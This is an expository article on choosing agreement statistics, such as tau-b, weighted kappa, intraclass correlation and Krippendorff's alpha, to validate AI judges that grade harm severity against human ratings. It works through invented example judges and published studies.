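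Judges also don't make full use of finer scales. They used at most 37 of the 101 values on the 0-to-100 scale, and DeepSeek gave multiples of five 99.6% of the time. Gondara and colleagues calculate the effective number of levels as the inverse of the share of tied pairs. By this measure, the 0-to-100 scale was worth 7 to 10 equally used levels, and the 1-to-5 scale about 3 to 4. The human raters in the 100-output example use the equivalent of 2.4 levels. Adding levels also doesn't guarantee a closer match with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared three scales and found the strongest agreement between humans and AI judges on a 0-to-5 scale and the weakest on a 0-to-10 scale.

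The advice about tau-a may not apply directly to harm grading. The reference in this study was GPT-4 scores of response quality, not human ratings of harm. Judging by the gap between tau-a and Somers' D, those scores seem to have tied only about 15% of the pairs within a prompt, so a finer format had plenty of real order to recover. Where humans tie 40% or 90% of pairs, much of the extra order from a finer format may be spurious, and neither tau-a nor Somers' D penalizes it.

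Gondara and colleagues also trained 66 models on the selected data and detected no difference in model quality between formats, though they warn that their test could have missed small differences.

Even when the goal is selection, tau-a can be higher for the less useful judge. Suppose a team can read only eight of the 100 outputs and wants the eight worst. Of the three invented judges, Judge A has the highest tau-a, at 0.57 compared with 0.48 for Judge B. But Judge A gives its top grade to 20 outputs, and eight drawn at random from those would include 3.2 of the eight worst on average. The eight outputs that Judge B grades highest include four. A tie at the top of the scale matters a great deal to a team that can read only a few outputs, but every version of tau gives it the same weight as a tie anywhere else.

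### When a tie is a mistake

According to *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024), a tie in tau-b means that the true order is uncertain, so a tied pair contributes less information. This interpretation doesn't fit a rater who gives two refusals a 0 because both are harmless.

Most human ties on severity scales are probably definite judgments of this kind. In the 100-output example, 1,770 of the 2,054 pairs that the humans tie are at level 0. Ties at higher levels are more doubtful. Two outputs at level 3 may differ a lot in harm and share a grade only because the scale has no level 4. Researchers can't identify such ties from the ratings alone, but they could show people a sample of the tied pairs side by side. If people consistently pick the same output as worse, the scale was too coarse.

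The same check works on the judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 then compared 7,000 pairs directly, with "tie" as an allowed answer. It almost always preferred one response, and its choices picked up quality differences that the separate scores had missed, so many of the original ties were errors.

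But a judge that always picks a side may not be detecting a difference. Gondara and colleagues had their judges compare each of 4,000 responses with an identical copy, so a tie was the only right answer. Qwen called a tie 99.6% of the time and DeepSeek 95.8%, but Nemotron did so only 42.3% of the time and otherwise mostly favored whichever copy came first. This test is easy to run and needs no human ratings.

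*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses a broader version of the idea. Some of its pairs have equivalent content and differ only in presentation, such as whether a response displays citations. Others have the same final answer but differ moderately in the quality of their reasoning. A good judge should tie the equivalent pairs but separate the others. For harm, the equivalent pairs could be two wordings of the same refusal, and the others could be the same dangerous advice with and without a key step.

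When the judge ties a pair that the humans ordered, it loses information, and how much depends on how far apart the two items are. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that judges are bound to be inconsistent on close pairs, but that errors there do little damage to an overall ranking, because its correctness depends on the pairs that are far apart. They support this with a simulation and two collections of human-rated texts, and they recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each gap size.

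Judges B and C look very different under that advice. Judge C ties 1,296 pairs that the humans order, but the humans put the outputs in each pair just one level apart. Judge B ties only 240 such pairs, so it looks about five times better by number of ties alone, but each of its tied pairs consists of a harmless output and one of the most harmful.

A harm evaluation could reduce this distortion by first checking whether the judge separates harmless outputs from harmful ones, and then calculating tau-b only on the outputs that the humans consider harmful. This removes the large block of ties at level 0 from the tau-b calculation. The machine translation conference WMT (2026) added a task similar to the first step, in which programs classify translations as error-free or not. It scores them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well two sets of yes/no answers match.

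| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs graded 0, out of 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Harmful outputs graded above 0, out of 40 | 40 | 36 | 20 |
| Tau-b on all 100 outputs | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Tau-b on the 40 harmful outputs | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

Judge B's tau-b falls from 0.86 to 0.48 because most of its earlier score came from placing harmful outputs above the 60 harmless ones. Judge C's problem is in the yes/no step, where it labels half of the harmful outputs harmless. Judge A labels every output harmful, so its Matthews coefficient is undefined, for the same reason that tau-b is undefined for a judge that gives every output the same rating. A team using this method should therefore look at the counts as well as the coefficient.

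## Weighted kappa: do judge and humans assign the same level?

Judge A grades 92 of the 100 outputs one level too high and still has a tau-b of 0.98. Weighted kappa reflects this offset because it compares the judge's level with the human level for each output, rather than comparing outputs with one another. It adds up a penalty for every mismatch and divides the total by the total expected by chance.

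### Observed and expected disagreement

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 for categories that have no order. It counts exact matches and corrects for those expected by chance. Judge B matches the human raters on 96 of 100 outputs. If we shuffled its 100 grades and assigned them to the outputs at random, some would still match. Judge B grades 64 outputs 0 and the human raters put 60% of the outputs at that level, so about 38.4 would match there. The other three levels would add 5.76, for a total of 44.16.

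Kappa is the judge's gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain. Here it is (96 − 44.16) / (100 − 44.16), or 0.93. A perfect match gives 1, a judge that does only as well as shuffled grades gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. A judge that grades every item 0 also gets a kappa of 0, because shuffling identical grades doesn't change its agreement with the humans, while tau-b is undefined for that judge.

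Counting mismatches gives the same result. Judge B has 4, chance would produce 55.84, and 1 − 4/55.84 is 0.93. But every mismatch counts the same here, so grading a 3 as a 0 costs no more than grading it as a 2. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, removed this limitation by giving each combination of levels a weight that reflects how serious the disagreement is:

weighted kappa = 1 − Σ(w × observed) / Σ(w × expected)

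The sums run over all cells of the agreement table. "Observed" is the number of outputs in a cell, "expected" is the average number that shuffling would put there, and w is the penalty for that cell, which is zero on the diagonal. Only the relative sizes of the penalties matter, since doubling them all leaves kappa unchanged.

Researchers mostly set the penalties with either linear weights, which equal the number of levels between the two grades, or quadratic weights, which equal the square of that number. The next table sorts Judge B's outputs by the size of the error.

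| Levels apart | Observed | Expected by chance | Linear weight | Quadratic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 44.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 31.04 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 17.28 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.52 | 3 | 9 |

Multiplying each count by its weight and adding up gives the totals for the formula.

| | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed penalty | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| Expected penalty | 55.84 | 88.16 | 167.84 |
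| Kappa | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Shuffling is only a reference point, and some statisticians reject it. In *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables*, Warrens (2013) cites the objection that nothing justifies assuming that chance ratings would follow the marginals, which makes it hard to say how large kappa should be. Shuffling also makes kappa sensitive to prevalence, because the marginals set the expected penalty.

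### When heavier penalties lower kappa

Judge B's three kappas are in an unusual order, since quadratic kappa is normally the highest and unweighted kappa the lowest. *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example, in which two observers rated the same teacher on 35 items with four levels. Unweighted kappa was 0.61, linear kappa 0.68 and quadratic kappa 0.77.

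All the observers' disagreements were one level apart. All three schemes give a one-level disagreement a penalty of 1, so the observed penalty stayed the same. The expected penalty rose because chance would also have produced larger disagreements, so kappa rose too. In *Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa*, Warrens (2012) discusses tables where no disagreement exceeds one level.

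Judge B's errors are all three levels off. Switching from no weights to linear weights triples its observed penalty but raises the expected penalty by only 58%, so kappa falls. It falls again with quadratic weights for the same reason.

For three-level scales, Warrens shows that the usual order reverses exactly when the ratio of observed to chance-expected disagreements is larger for two-level disagreements than for one-level ones. The same comparison explains Judge B's result on four levels, because Judge B makes 53% as many three-level errors as chance would produce and no one- or two-level errors. Such cases seem to be rare. Warrens found the reversed order in only one published table, which was in Cohen's 1960 paper.

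A few large disagreements can produce the same quadratic kappa as many small ones. In another of Warrens's tables, two raters sorted 80 cases into good recovery, moderate disability and severe disability. They disagreed on 15, all but one by a single level, and their quadratic kappa was 0.79, the same as Judge B's. Their unweighted kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.93 for Judge B. If the report gives both kappas, readers can tell that Judge B's errors are few but large.

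Weighted kappa can also distinguish judges that score alike on tau. The next table compares Judge B with three variations that each get four outputs wrong.

| Error on four outputs | Tau-b | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 graded 0 (Judge B) | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Level 3 graded 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Level 3 graded 2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
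| Level 1 graded 0 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Both weighted kappas separate the two judges that share a tau-b of 0.95, giving a lower score to the one that underrates the worst outputs. Unweighted kappa is 0.93 in every row.

### Offset, spread and scatter

Quadratic kappa has a second formula, which uses only summary figures for the two sets of grades:

quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance / (human variance + judge variance + squared difference in means)

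Variance measures how widely one rater's grades spread around their mean, and covariance measures how far the two raters' grades rise and fall together. (The formula assumes that both are averages over all n outputs. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead, in which case the last term needs a factor of n/(n − 1).)

For Judge B, the human ratings have a mean of 0.68 and a variance of 0.938, and the judge's ratings have a mean of 0.56 and a variance of 0.726. The covariance is 0.659, so the formula gives 1.318 / 1.678, which is 0.79 again.

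If you drop the difference in means from the formula for quadratic kappa, you get one version of the intraclass correlation, which psychologists and doctors often use for numerical ratings. If you then replace the average of the two variances with their geometric mean, you get Pearson's correlation. When the two sets of grades are positively correlated, quadratic kappa never exceeds this intraclass correlation, which never exceeds Pearson's.

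| Statistic | Formula | Lowered by | Judge B | The two observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | covariance / √(product of variances) | Scatter | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Intraclass correlation | 2 × covariance / (sum of variances) | Scatter, unequal spread | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Quadratic kappa | 2 × covariance / (sum of variances + squared difference in means) | Scatter, unequal spread, offset | 0.79 | 0.77 |

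*Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa* (Warrens, 2014) shows that quadratic kappa, the intraclass correlation and Pearson's correlation are all weighted kappas with squared penalties, and that they differ only in how they measure the distance between two grades. Quadratic kappa uses the raw grades. The intraclass correlation first subtracts each rater's mean, so a constant offset between raters doesn't lower it. Pearson's correlation also divides by each rater's standard deviation, which removes any difference in how widely the raters spread their grades.

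The gap between quadratic kappa and the intraclass correlation therefore measures offset. If a judge rated every output in the example one level higher than the human raters did, on a scale with a spare level at the top, Pearson's correlation and the intraclass correlation would both be 1, but quadratic kappa would be 0.65.

The gap between the intraclass correlation and Pearson's correlation measures how much the judge's and humans' ratings differ in spread. If the judge's ratings have the same mean as the humans' but twice the standard deviation, Pearson's correlation can be 1, but the intraclass correlation cannot exceed 0.8. Smaller differences in spread have little effect; if one standard deviation is 1.4 times the other, the gap is at most about 0.05.

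Judge B's three figures lie within 0.02 of one another. Its problem is scatter from four very wrong grades, so moving all its grades up or down would barely help. For the two observers, the figure drops from 0.81 to 0.77 because the second was stricter and gave a 3 to seven items that the first had given a 4.

De Raadt and colleagues show that these gaps widen as agreement rises, which makes them harder to see when the judge is poor. A judge whose grades barely correlate with the human ones can have a large offset and still get three similar, low figures, so researchers should also report the mean judge and human grades.

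The name "intraclass correlation" also covers several statistics. An offset does not change ICC(3,1), the version in the table, but it lowers ICC(2,1), which comes very close to quadratic kappa in large samples. If a paper reports an intraclass correlation without naming the version, readers can't tell whether an offset would have lowered it.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

In the table of four-output errors, grading a 3 as a 2 and grading a 1 as a 0 give the same linear kappa (0.96) and the same quadratic kappa (0.98). Both errors are off by one level, so both get a penalty of 1, even though a severity rubric doesn't define the distance between its levels.

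The main objection to weighted kappa is that the choice of weights is arbitrary. Linear weights assume that the levels are equally spaced. Quadratic weights assume this too, and count a three-level error as nine times as bad as a one-level error. De Raadt and colleagues write that statisticians generally regard this arbitrariness as a weakness, and they name two pairs of researchers who recommend against weighted kappa because of it. Tinsley and Weiss insisted in 1975 on measuring agreement as well as association, but by 2000 they advised against using weighted kappa to do so. Soeken and Prescott warned in 1986 of "the serious distortions" that weights can create when no established theory supports them.

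Quadratic weights became the usual choice because Fleiss and Cohen showed in 1973 that, in large samples, quadratic kappa works as an intraclass correlation. Researchers can therefore read it as the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the things rated. This has little to do with how serious the errors are. Warrens finds it odd that this one argument decided the choice of weights, especially as it applies more exactly to other versions of weighted kappa. He suggests that researchers with ordinal ratings could use a correlation such as Spearman's instead of weighted kappa. But Spearman's coefficient ignores any offset between the judge's grades and the humans', and detecting an offset is often the reason for measuring agreement.

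Switching to unweighted kappa or tau doesn't avoid the problem of weighting errors. Unweighted kappa treats a three-level error and a one-level error as equally bad, which is harder to defend on a severity scale than equal spacing between levels. Tau doesn't need distances between levels, but how much a mistake lowers it depends on the mix of outputs in the sample. Weighted kappa's weights are explicit, so a reader can see and change them.

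Another argument for linear weights is that linear kappa has a known interpretation, although Vanbelle, a statistician at Maastricht University, says it took some 30 years to find. Linear kappa is a weighted average of ordinary kappas, one for each place where the scale can be cut in two. On a scale from 0 to 3, the cuts correspond to three yes/no questions, which are whether the severity is at least 1, at least 2, and at least 3.

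| Question | Outputs the humans count | Outputs Judge B counts | Disagreements expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it level 1 or above? | 40 | 36 | 47.20 | 0.92 |
| Is it level 2 or above? | 20 | 16 | 29.60 | 0.86 |
| Is it level 3? | 8 | 4 | 11.36 | 0.65 |

The linear kappa of 0.86 is the average of the three kappas, weighted by their expected disagreements. This interpretation doesn't require harm to increase in equal steps, because an error counts once for every cut it crosses. However, the cuts don't contribute equally. Judge B does worst at deciding whether an output belongs at the top level, and that cut contributes only 13% of the average. A team worried about the worst outputs should look at the three kappas separately.

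The cuts also limit how much the choice of spacing can matter. Suppose a team assigns its own size to each of the three steps and charges an error the sum of the steps it crosses. Whatever sizes it picks, the result is still an average of the same three kappas, so Judge B's score must lie between 0.65 and 0.92. (Quadratic penalties don't add up in this way, so the limits don't apply to them.)

Researchers can also check whether a comparison between judges gives the same result with different weights. One option is the set of weights that the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti proposed for scales whose first level means absence, such as "no disability". Severity scales that start at "no harm" also have this form. On a three-level scale, the penalty is 2 for confusing absent with moderate, 1 for confusing moderate with severe, and 3 for confusing absent with severe. Warrens notes that researchers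 have largely ignored these weights, although many scales have this form.

The next table extends the idea to four levels by counting the first step double. It also covers the opposite assumption, that the last step matters most.

| Error on four outputs | Equal steps | First step double | Last step double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 graded 0 (Judge B) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Level 3 graded 2 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
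| Level 1 graded 0 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Judge B comes last under all three assumptions, so a dispute about spacing is no reason to doubt that it is the worst judge. The other two change places depending on which step counts double, so choosing between them requires a non-statistical judgment about which mistake is worse.

Weights can also depend on the direction of an error. Cohen pointed out that unequal penalties for opposite errors make weighted kappa suitable for testing one rater against a standard, which is how researchers use human ratings to check a judge. With linear weights, Judge B scores 0.86, and a judge that makes the opposite mistake, giving four harmless outputs a 3, scores 0.88. If the weights penalize grading too low twice as much as grading too high, Judge B's kappa falls to 0.83 and the other judge's rises to 0.92.

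Weighted kappas from studies that use different weights are generally not comparable, and a researcher who tries several sets of weights could report only the highest kappa. Choosing the weights before collecting the ratings prevents such selective reporting. Publishing the agreement table, which has only sixteen cells for a four-level scale, also lets readers apply their own weights.

### What quadratic weights can hide

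Squaring the distances would have some strange effects even if the levels were equally spaced. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) shows one with a three-level table in which x is the number of items that both raters put at the middle level.

| | Rater 2: low | Rater 2: middle | Rater 2: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: low | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater 1: middle | 4 | x | 1 |
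| Rater 1: high | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Raising x adds nothing but perfect matches, yet quadratic kappa stays the same.

| x | Items | Exact agreement | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 45% | 0.165 | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 | 50 | 68% | 0.459 | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 100 | 84% | 0.565 | 0.541 | 0.500 |

In all three cases, the observed quadratic penalty is 22 and the expected penalty is 44. The added matches don't change the observed penalty because agreement carries no penalty. They don't change the expected penalty because Rater 1 uses "low" and "high" equally often, so this rater's mean is exactly the middle level. Items that both raters put at that level don't add to the variation that quadratic kappa measures.

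The same thing happens on any scale with an odd number of levels if one rater's marginals are symmetrical. Severity samples are rarely symmetrical unless researchers balance them, because harmless outputs dominate. A validation set with equal numbers of outputs at each level of a 1-to-5 scale meets the condition exactly.

This result is a smaller problem than it seems, because quadratic kappa would still fall if the raters disagreed on those middle items. Also, 71 matches at the middle level are little evidence of whether two raters can tell low from high. But someone who wants to know how often a judge gives the right level would expect 84% agreement to score higher than 45%. In this respect quadratic kappa behaves more like a measure of association, as Graham and Jackson observed in 1993.

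In another, more extreme table from Warrens, two raters agree on 20 of 30 items, but their quadratic kappa is 0. Of the six items that the second rater calls "low", the first rater calls one low, three middle and two high. The first rater's answers are split the same way for the six items that the second rater calls "high". This makes the covariance, and therefore quadratic kappa, zero. Linear kappa, which gives some credit for the 17 items that both raters put in the middle, is 0.198.

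Quadratic kappa can also be high when exact agreement is low. In a five-level table from the same paper, the raters agree exactly on only 12 of 30 items and differ by one level on the rest. Quadratic kappa is 0.775, linear kappa is 0.545, and unweighted kappa is 0.259. Warrens recommends linear weights to anyone reporting a single measure of agreement. This is sensible when the judge's exact grade matters, although linear weights are somewhat less sensitive to rare, large errors like Judge B's.

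Quadratic kappa also tends to rise with the number of levels under a wide range of conditions, while linear kappa seems less sensitive to it (Brenner and Kliebsch, 1996, *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*).

To see how large the effect can be, suppose there are 160 outputs, 20 at each level of a 0-to-7 scale like Microsoft's. At every level, the judge grades five outputs one level too high and five one level too low, except where the grade would fall off the scale. Merging neighboring levels in pairs converts the same grades to a four-level scale. Merging once more leaves only pass and fail, with 4 on the original scale as the lowest failing grade.

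| Levels | Exact agreement | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56% | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The judge's grades are the same in every row. On the eight-level scale, its quadratic kappa looks almost perfect and its unweighted kappa looks mediocre. Linear kappa changes little from row to row. With two levels, all three kappas are always equal because every error is the same size. A quadratic kappa from a 0-to-10 severity scale is therefore not directly comparable with one from a 0-to-3 scale.

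Fixed standards for a "good" kappa have the same problem. Researchers often call a kappa of 0.80 good or excellent whatever the weights. Warrens argues for a stricter standard for quadratic kappa than for unweighted kappa because quadratic kappa is usually higher, and he suspects that its higher values partly explain its popularity.

### More than two raters

Weighted kappa compares two raters, but a validation study may have several people rating each output. Researchers can extend it by comparing every pair of raters. Warrens describes one version that adds up the observed and expected penalties over all pairs before dividing, and another that averages the kappas of the individual pairs. The two can give different results, so researchers should state which they used.

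Krippendorff's alpha is closely related to weighted kappa, but it works for any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. Like weighted kappa, it equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha calculates expected disagreement from all the ratings pooled together, whereas kappa keeps each rater's marginals separate. Alpha therefore treats the raters as interchangeable, which suits a group of human raters better than it suits a judge and the people who serve as its standard.

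The ordinal version of alpha calculates the distances between levels from the data. The distance between two levels is the number of ratings between them plus half the ratings at each of the two levels, and the penalty is the square of that distance. This seems to answer the objection that weights are arbitrary, because nobody has to choose them.

The distances between levels depend on the mix of cases. Judge B and the human raters gave 200 ratings: 124 at level 0, 40 at level 1, 24 at level 2 and 12 at level 3. The distance from 0 to 1 is half of 124 plus half of 40, or 82, and the distance from 2 to 3 is half of 24 plus half of 12, or 18. After squaring, confusing a harmless output with a mild one is penalized about 21 times as heavily as confusing the top two levels.

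Judge B's ordinal alpha is 0.86. The variation that grades four level-1 outputs as harmless has an alpha of 0.95, and the one that grades four level-3 outputs as level 2 has an alpha above 0.99. If level 3 means death and level 2 means injury, few safety teams would accept a smaller penalty for the second error than for the first.

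## Where the two statistics disagree

Tau-b and quadratic kappa put the three invented judges in exactly opposite orders, and linear kappa gives a third.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.74 | A |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.87 | C |
| Linear kappa | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.68 | B |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.10 | 0.93 | 0.37 | B |

A team that compares judges on a single number could therefore end up with a judge that grades nearly everything a level too high (A), calls half of the worst outputs harmless (B), or uses only the two ends of the scale (C).

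### Where the scores come from

Judges A and C never reverse a pair, so only ties lower their tau-b. The humans order 2,896 pairs. Judge A ties 96 of them because the cap at 3 merges the twelve outputs at level 2 with the eight at level 3, and Judge C ties 1,296. Neither judge orders a pair that the humans tied, so each judge's tau-b is the square root of the share of human-ordered pairs that the judge also orders. That share is 97% for Judge A and 55% for Judge C, which gives tau-b values of 0.98 and 0.74. Judge B ties 240 pairs and reverses another 128.

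Kappa depends on how many outputs each judge gets wrong and by how much. The next table lists the observed penalty, then the penalty expected by chance.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs one level off | 92 | 0 | 32 |
| Outputs three levels off | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Unweighted penalties | 92 and 84 | 4 and 55.84 | 32 and 50.4 |
| Linear penalties | 92 and 128.8 | 12 and 88.16 | 32 and 100.8 |
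| Quadratic penalties | 92 and 242.4 | 36 and 167.84 | 32 and 238.4 |

Heavier weights raise kappa for Judges A and C, whose errors are all one level off, and lower it for Judge B.

Judge A's unweighted kappa is negative because the judge matches the humans on 8 outputs, fewer than the 16 that shuffled grades would match. Shuffling would sometimes give a 1 to an output that the humans rated 1, which Judge A never does. Real raters can also have a negative unweighted kappa. For one teacher in the data that de Raadt and colleagues analyzed, two observers had an unweighted kappa of −0.07, a quadratic kappa of 0.29 and a tau-b of 0.26.

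Judge B scores higher than Judge C with linear weights but lower with quadratic weights. Squaring the distances raises the total penalty for Judge B's four errors from 12 to 36, slightly more than the 32 for Judge C's 32 errors. But most of Judge C's lead comes from its higher expected penalty, since Judge B would still score only 0.81 if its observed penalty were also 32. Judge C gives only 0s and 3s, so shuffling its grades would often put them two or three levels away from the human ones, which makes its observed penalty small relative to the expected one.

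Weighted kappa can also penalize disagreements by the distance between ratings raised to a power other than 1 (linear) or 2 (quadratic). Judge B has the higher kappa for powers up to about 1.6, and Judge C has the higher kappa for powers from there up to 2. No severity rubric provides a basis for choosing a power above or below 1.6.

Judge A's low quadratic kappa comes almost entirely from its offset, as a comparison with the two correlations that ignore offsets shows.

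| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Judge A's mean grade is 1.60, while the humans' is 0.68. This offset accounts for 0.33 of the 0.38 gap between the judge's quadratic kappa and a perfect score. The cap at the top of the scale accounts for the remaining 0.05.

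Subtracting one from all of Judge A's grades would raise its quadratic kappa to 0.95 and its linear kappa to 0.91, both the highest of the three judges. Its tau-b would stay at 0.98. So tau-b is a good guide to how useful Judge A could be after a correction, while kappa is a good guide to how far its current grades can be trusted. Even after the correction, Judge A would never give a 3, because the cap has already merged the top two levels.

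### Reversals among real judges

When an AI judge agrees poorly with people, it can be unclear whether it ranked the items in the wrong order or only gave them the wrong levels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries by Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with the median expert rating. For fluency, ordinal alpha on 320 summaries was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen, both worse than chance.

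An offset between the judges' scores and the experts' may explain part of this. The rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the dataset is in lower case, so the judges may have marked them all down. A rank correlation could then be higher than the alpha. The judges' internal activations also seem to have contained more information about fluency than their scores did. A simple model trained on Gemma's activations predicted the expert ratings with an alpha of 0.56, and one trained on Qwen's reached 0.60.

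Physics marking provides a more direct comparison. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, and also averaged their marks into a "committee" mark. It reports both quadratic kappa and Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, doesn't change if every mark shifts by the same amount. The models saw no solution in one condition and a deliberately incorrect one in another.

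| Condition | Marker | Spearman's correlation | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solution | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| No solution | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.820 | 0.865 |
| False solution | Committee | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| False solution | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.744 | 0.817 |

In the no-solution condition, Gemini had the highest Spearman correlation of the five models and Claude the highest quadratic kappa, but the differences are too small to matter. The two statistics disagreed more in the false-solution condition, where the committee ordered the answers best but had a lower quadratic kappa than Gemini and Claude. Its marks were off by an average of 32% of the available marks, compared with 22% for Gemini. Averaging probably cancelled out some of the models' individual ordering errors, but it couldn't remove an error that most of them shared.

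Yeadon and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that a false solution makes the marks less accurate but leaves the order of the answers intact. For all five models, the false solution lowered Spearman's correlation more than quadratic kappa. For Grok 4.1, Spearman's correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.62 and kappa from 0.85 to 0.72. This is probably because the false solution didn't shift all the marks equally. Some correct answers got almost no marks because they differed from the false solution, which put them level with or below the wrong answers. Only a shift that affects all outputs alike leaves their order unchanged, and a real judge's harshness may not affect them all alike.

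Small samples can produce reversals too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares AI graders on Thai bar exam essays. Claude's scores had a higher weighted kappa with Gemini's (0.71) than with GPT-5.4 Pro's (0.63), but a lower Spearman's correlation with Gemini's (0.71) than with GPT-5.4 Pro's (0.83). These figures come from 15 answers, so the reversal could easily be chance.

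### How often the choice matters

Some statisticians think the choice rarely makes a difference. De Raadt and colleagues report that in simulations Parker and colleagues ran in 2013, quadratic kappa was usually within 0.15 of Kendall's and Pearson's correlations. Linear kappa usually gave quite different values. The gaps tended to be smaller on scales with two or three levels than on scales with five or more.

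De Raadt and colleagues then tested the question more thoroughly by simulating two raters who each graded 200 items on five levels. They drew 10,000 samples under each of eight conditions. The raters' underlying scores had a correlation of either 0.80 (high agreement) or 0.40 (medium agreement). Their means were either equal or half a standard deviation apart, and their variances were either equal or 0.69 and 1.44. The researchers counted two statistics as leading to the same conclusion if they came within 0.10 of each other on a sample, a limit they call "somewhat arbitrary".

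The next table shows how often tau-b came within 0.10 of each weighted kappa. It also gives the correlation between tau-b and quadratic kappa across the 10,000 samples.

| Agreement | Means | Variances | Within 0.10 of quadratic kappa | Correlation with quadratic kappa | Within 0.10 of linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Equal | Equal | 7,636 | 0.99 | 9,043 |
| High | Equal | Unequal | 9,965 | 0.96 | 3,133 |
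| High | Unequal | Equal | 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| High | Unequal | Unequal | 10,000 | 0.87 | 7 |
| Medium | Equal | Equal | 9,993 | 0.99 | 9,876 |
| Medium | Equal | Unequal | 10,000 | 0.99 | 9,534 |
| Medium | Unequal | Equal | 10,000 | 0.96 | 7,304 |
| Medium | Unequal | Unequal | 10,000 | 0.96 | 6,886 |

They conclude that, for their data, it doesn't really matter whether a researcher uses quadratic kappa or one of the four correlations they studied, including tau-b. The table supports this under the 0.10 rule.

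In the third row, giving one rater an offset increased the number of samples in which the two statistics were within 0.10 of each other from 7,636 to all 10,000. This is unexpected, since only kappa responds to an offset and the two should have moved apart. When errors are ordinary scatter, tau-b tends to be somewhat lower than Pearson's correlation. Quadratic kappa is almost the same as Pearson's correlation if the raters have equal means and variances, so it starts out higher than tau-b. The offset then lowers kappa to about where tau-b already was.

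The correlations show that the two statistics are sensitive to different things. In the same row, the correlation between them drops from 0.99 to 0.86, which leaves about a quarter of the variation in one unexplained by the other. All the samples in a row come from the same pair of simulated raters, so the correlation measures whether chance differences between samples move both statistics together, but doesn't directly measure whether the statistics would rank different judges the same way.

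The conclusion also doesn't extend to linear kappa. When agreement was high and the means were unequal, linear kappa came within 0.10 of tau-b in at most 11 of 10,000 samples. A researcher who follows Warrens's advice to use linear weights therefore can't assume that tau-b would have had a similar value.

### Pathologists and classroom observers

Data from real raters are a better test of whether the two statistics rank judges alike. De Raadt and colleagues reanalyzed a 1967 study in which seven pathologists sorted 118 biopsies of the cervix into five categories, from negative to invasive cancer. Tau-b and quadratic kappa were within 0.10 of each other for 19 of the 21 pairs of pathologists. The two exceptions, with gaps of 0.11 and 0.12, were the pairs whose mean grades differed most, by almost 0.9 of a level.

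Suppose pathologist 1 is the human standard and the other six are candidate judges. Pathologist 1's mean grade was 2.63.

| Candidate | Mean grade | Tau-b | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 7 | 2.35 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Pathologist 2 | 2.55 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Pathologist 4 | 2.03 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Pathologist 5 | 2.65 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Pathologist 3 | 2.20 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pathologist 6 | 1.76 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

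Pathologists 7 and 2 are the top two on both statistics, and pathologist 6 is last. Pathologist 4 ranks third on tau-b but fifth on quadratic kappa, because pathologist 4's grades averaged 0.6 of a level lower than the standard's. Pathologists 4 and 5 score almost the same on tau-b, but pathologist 5 is clearly better on quadratic kappa.

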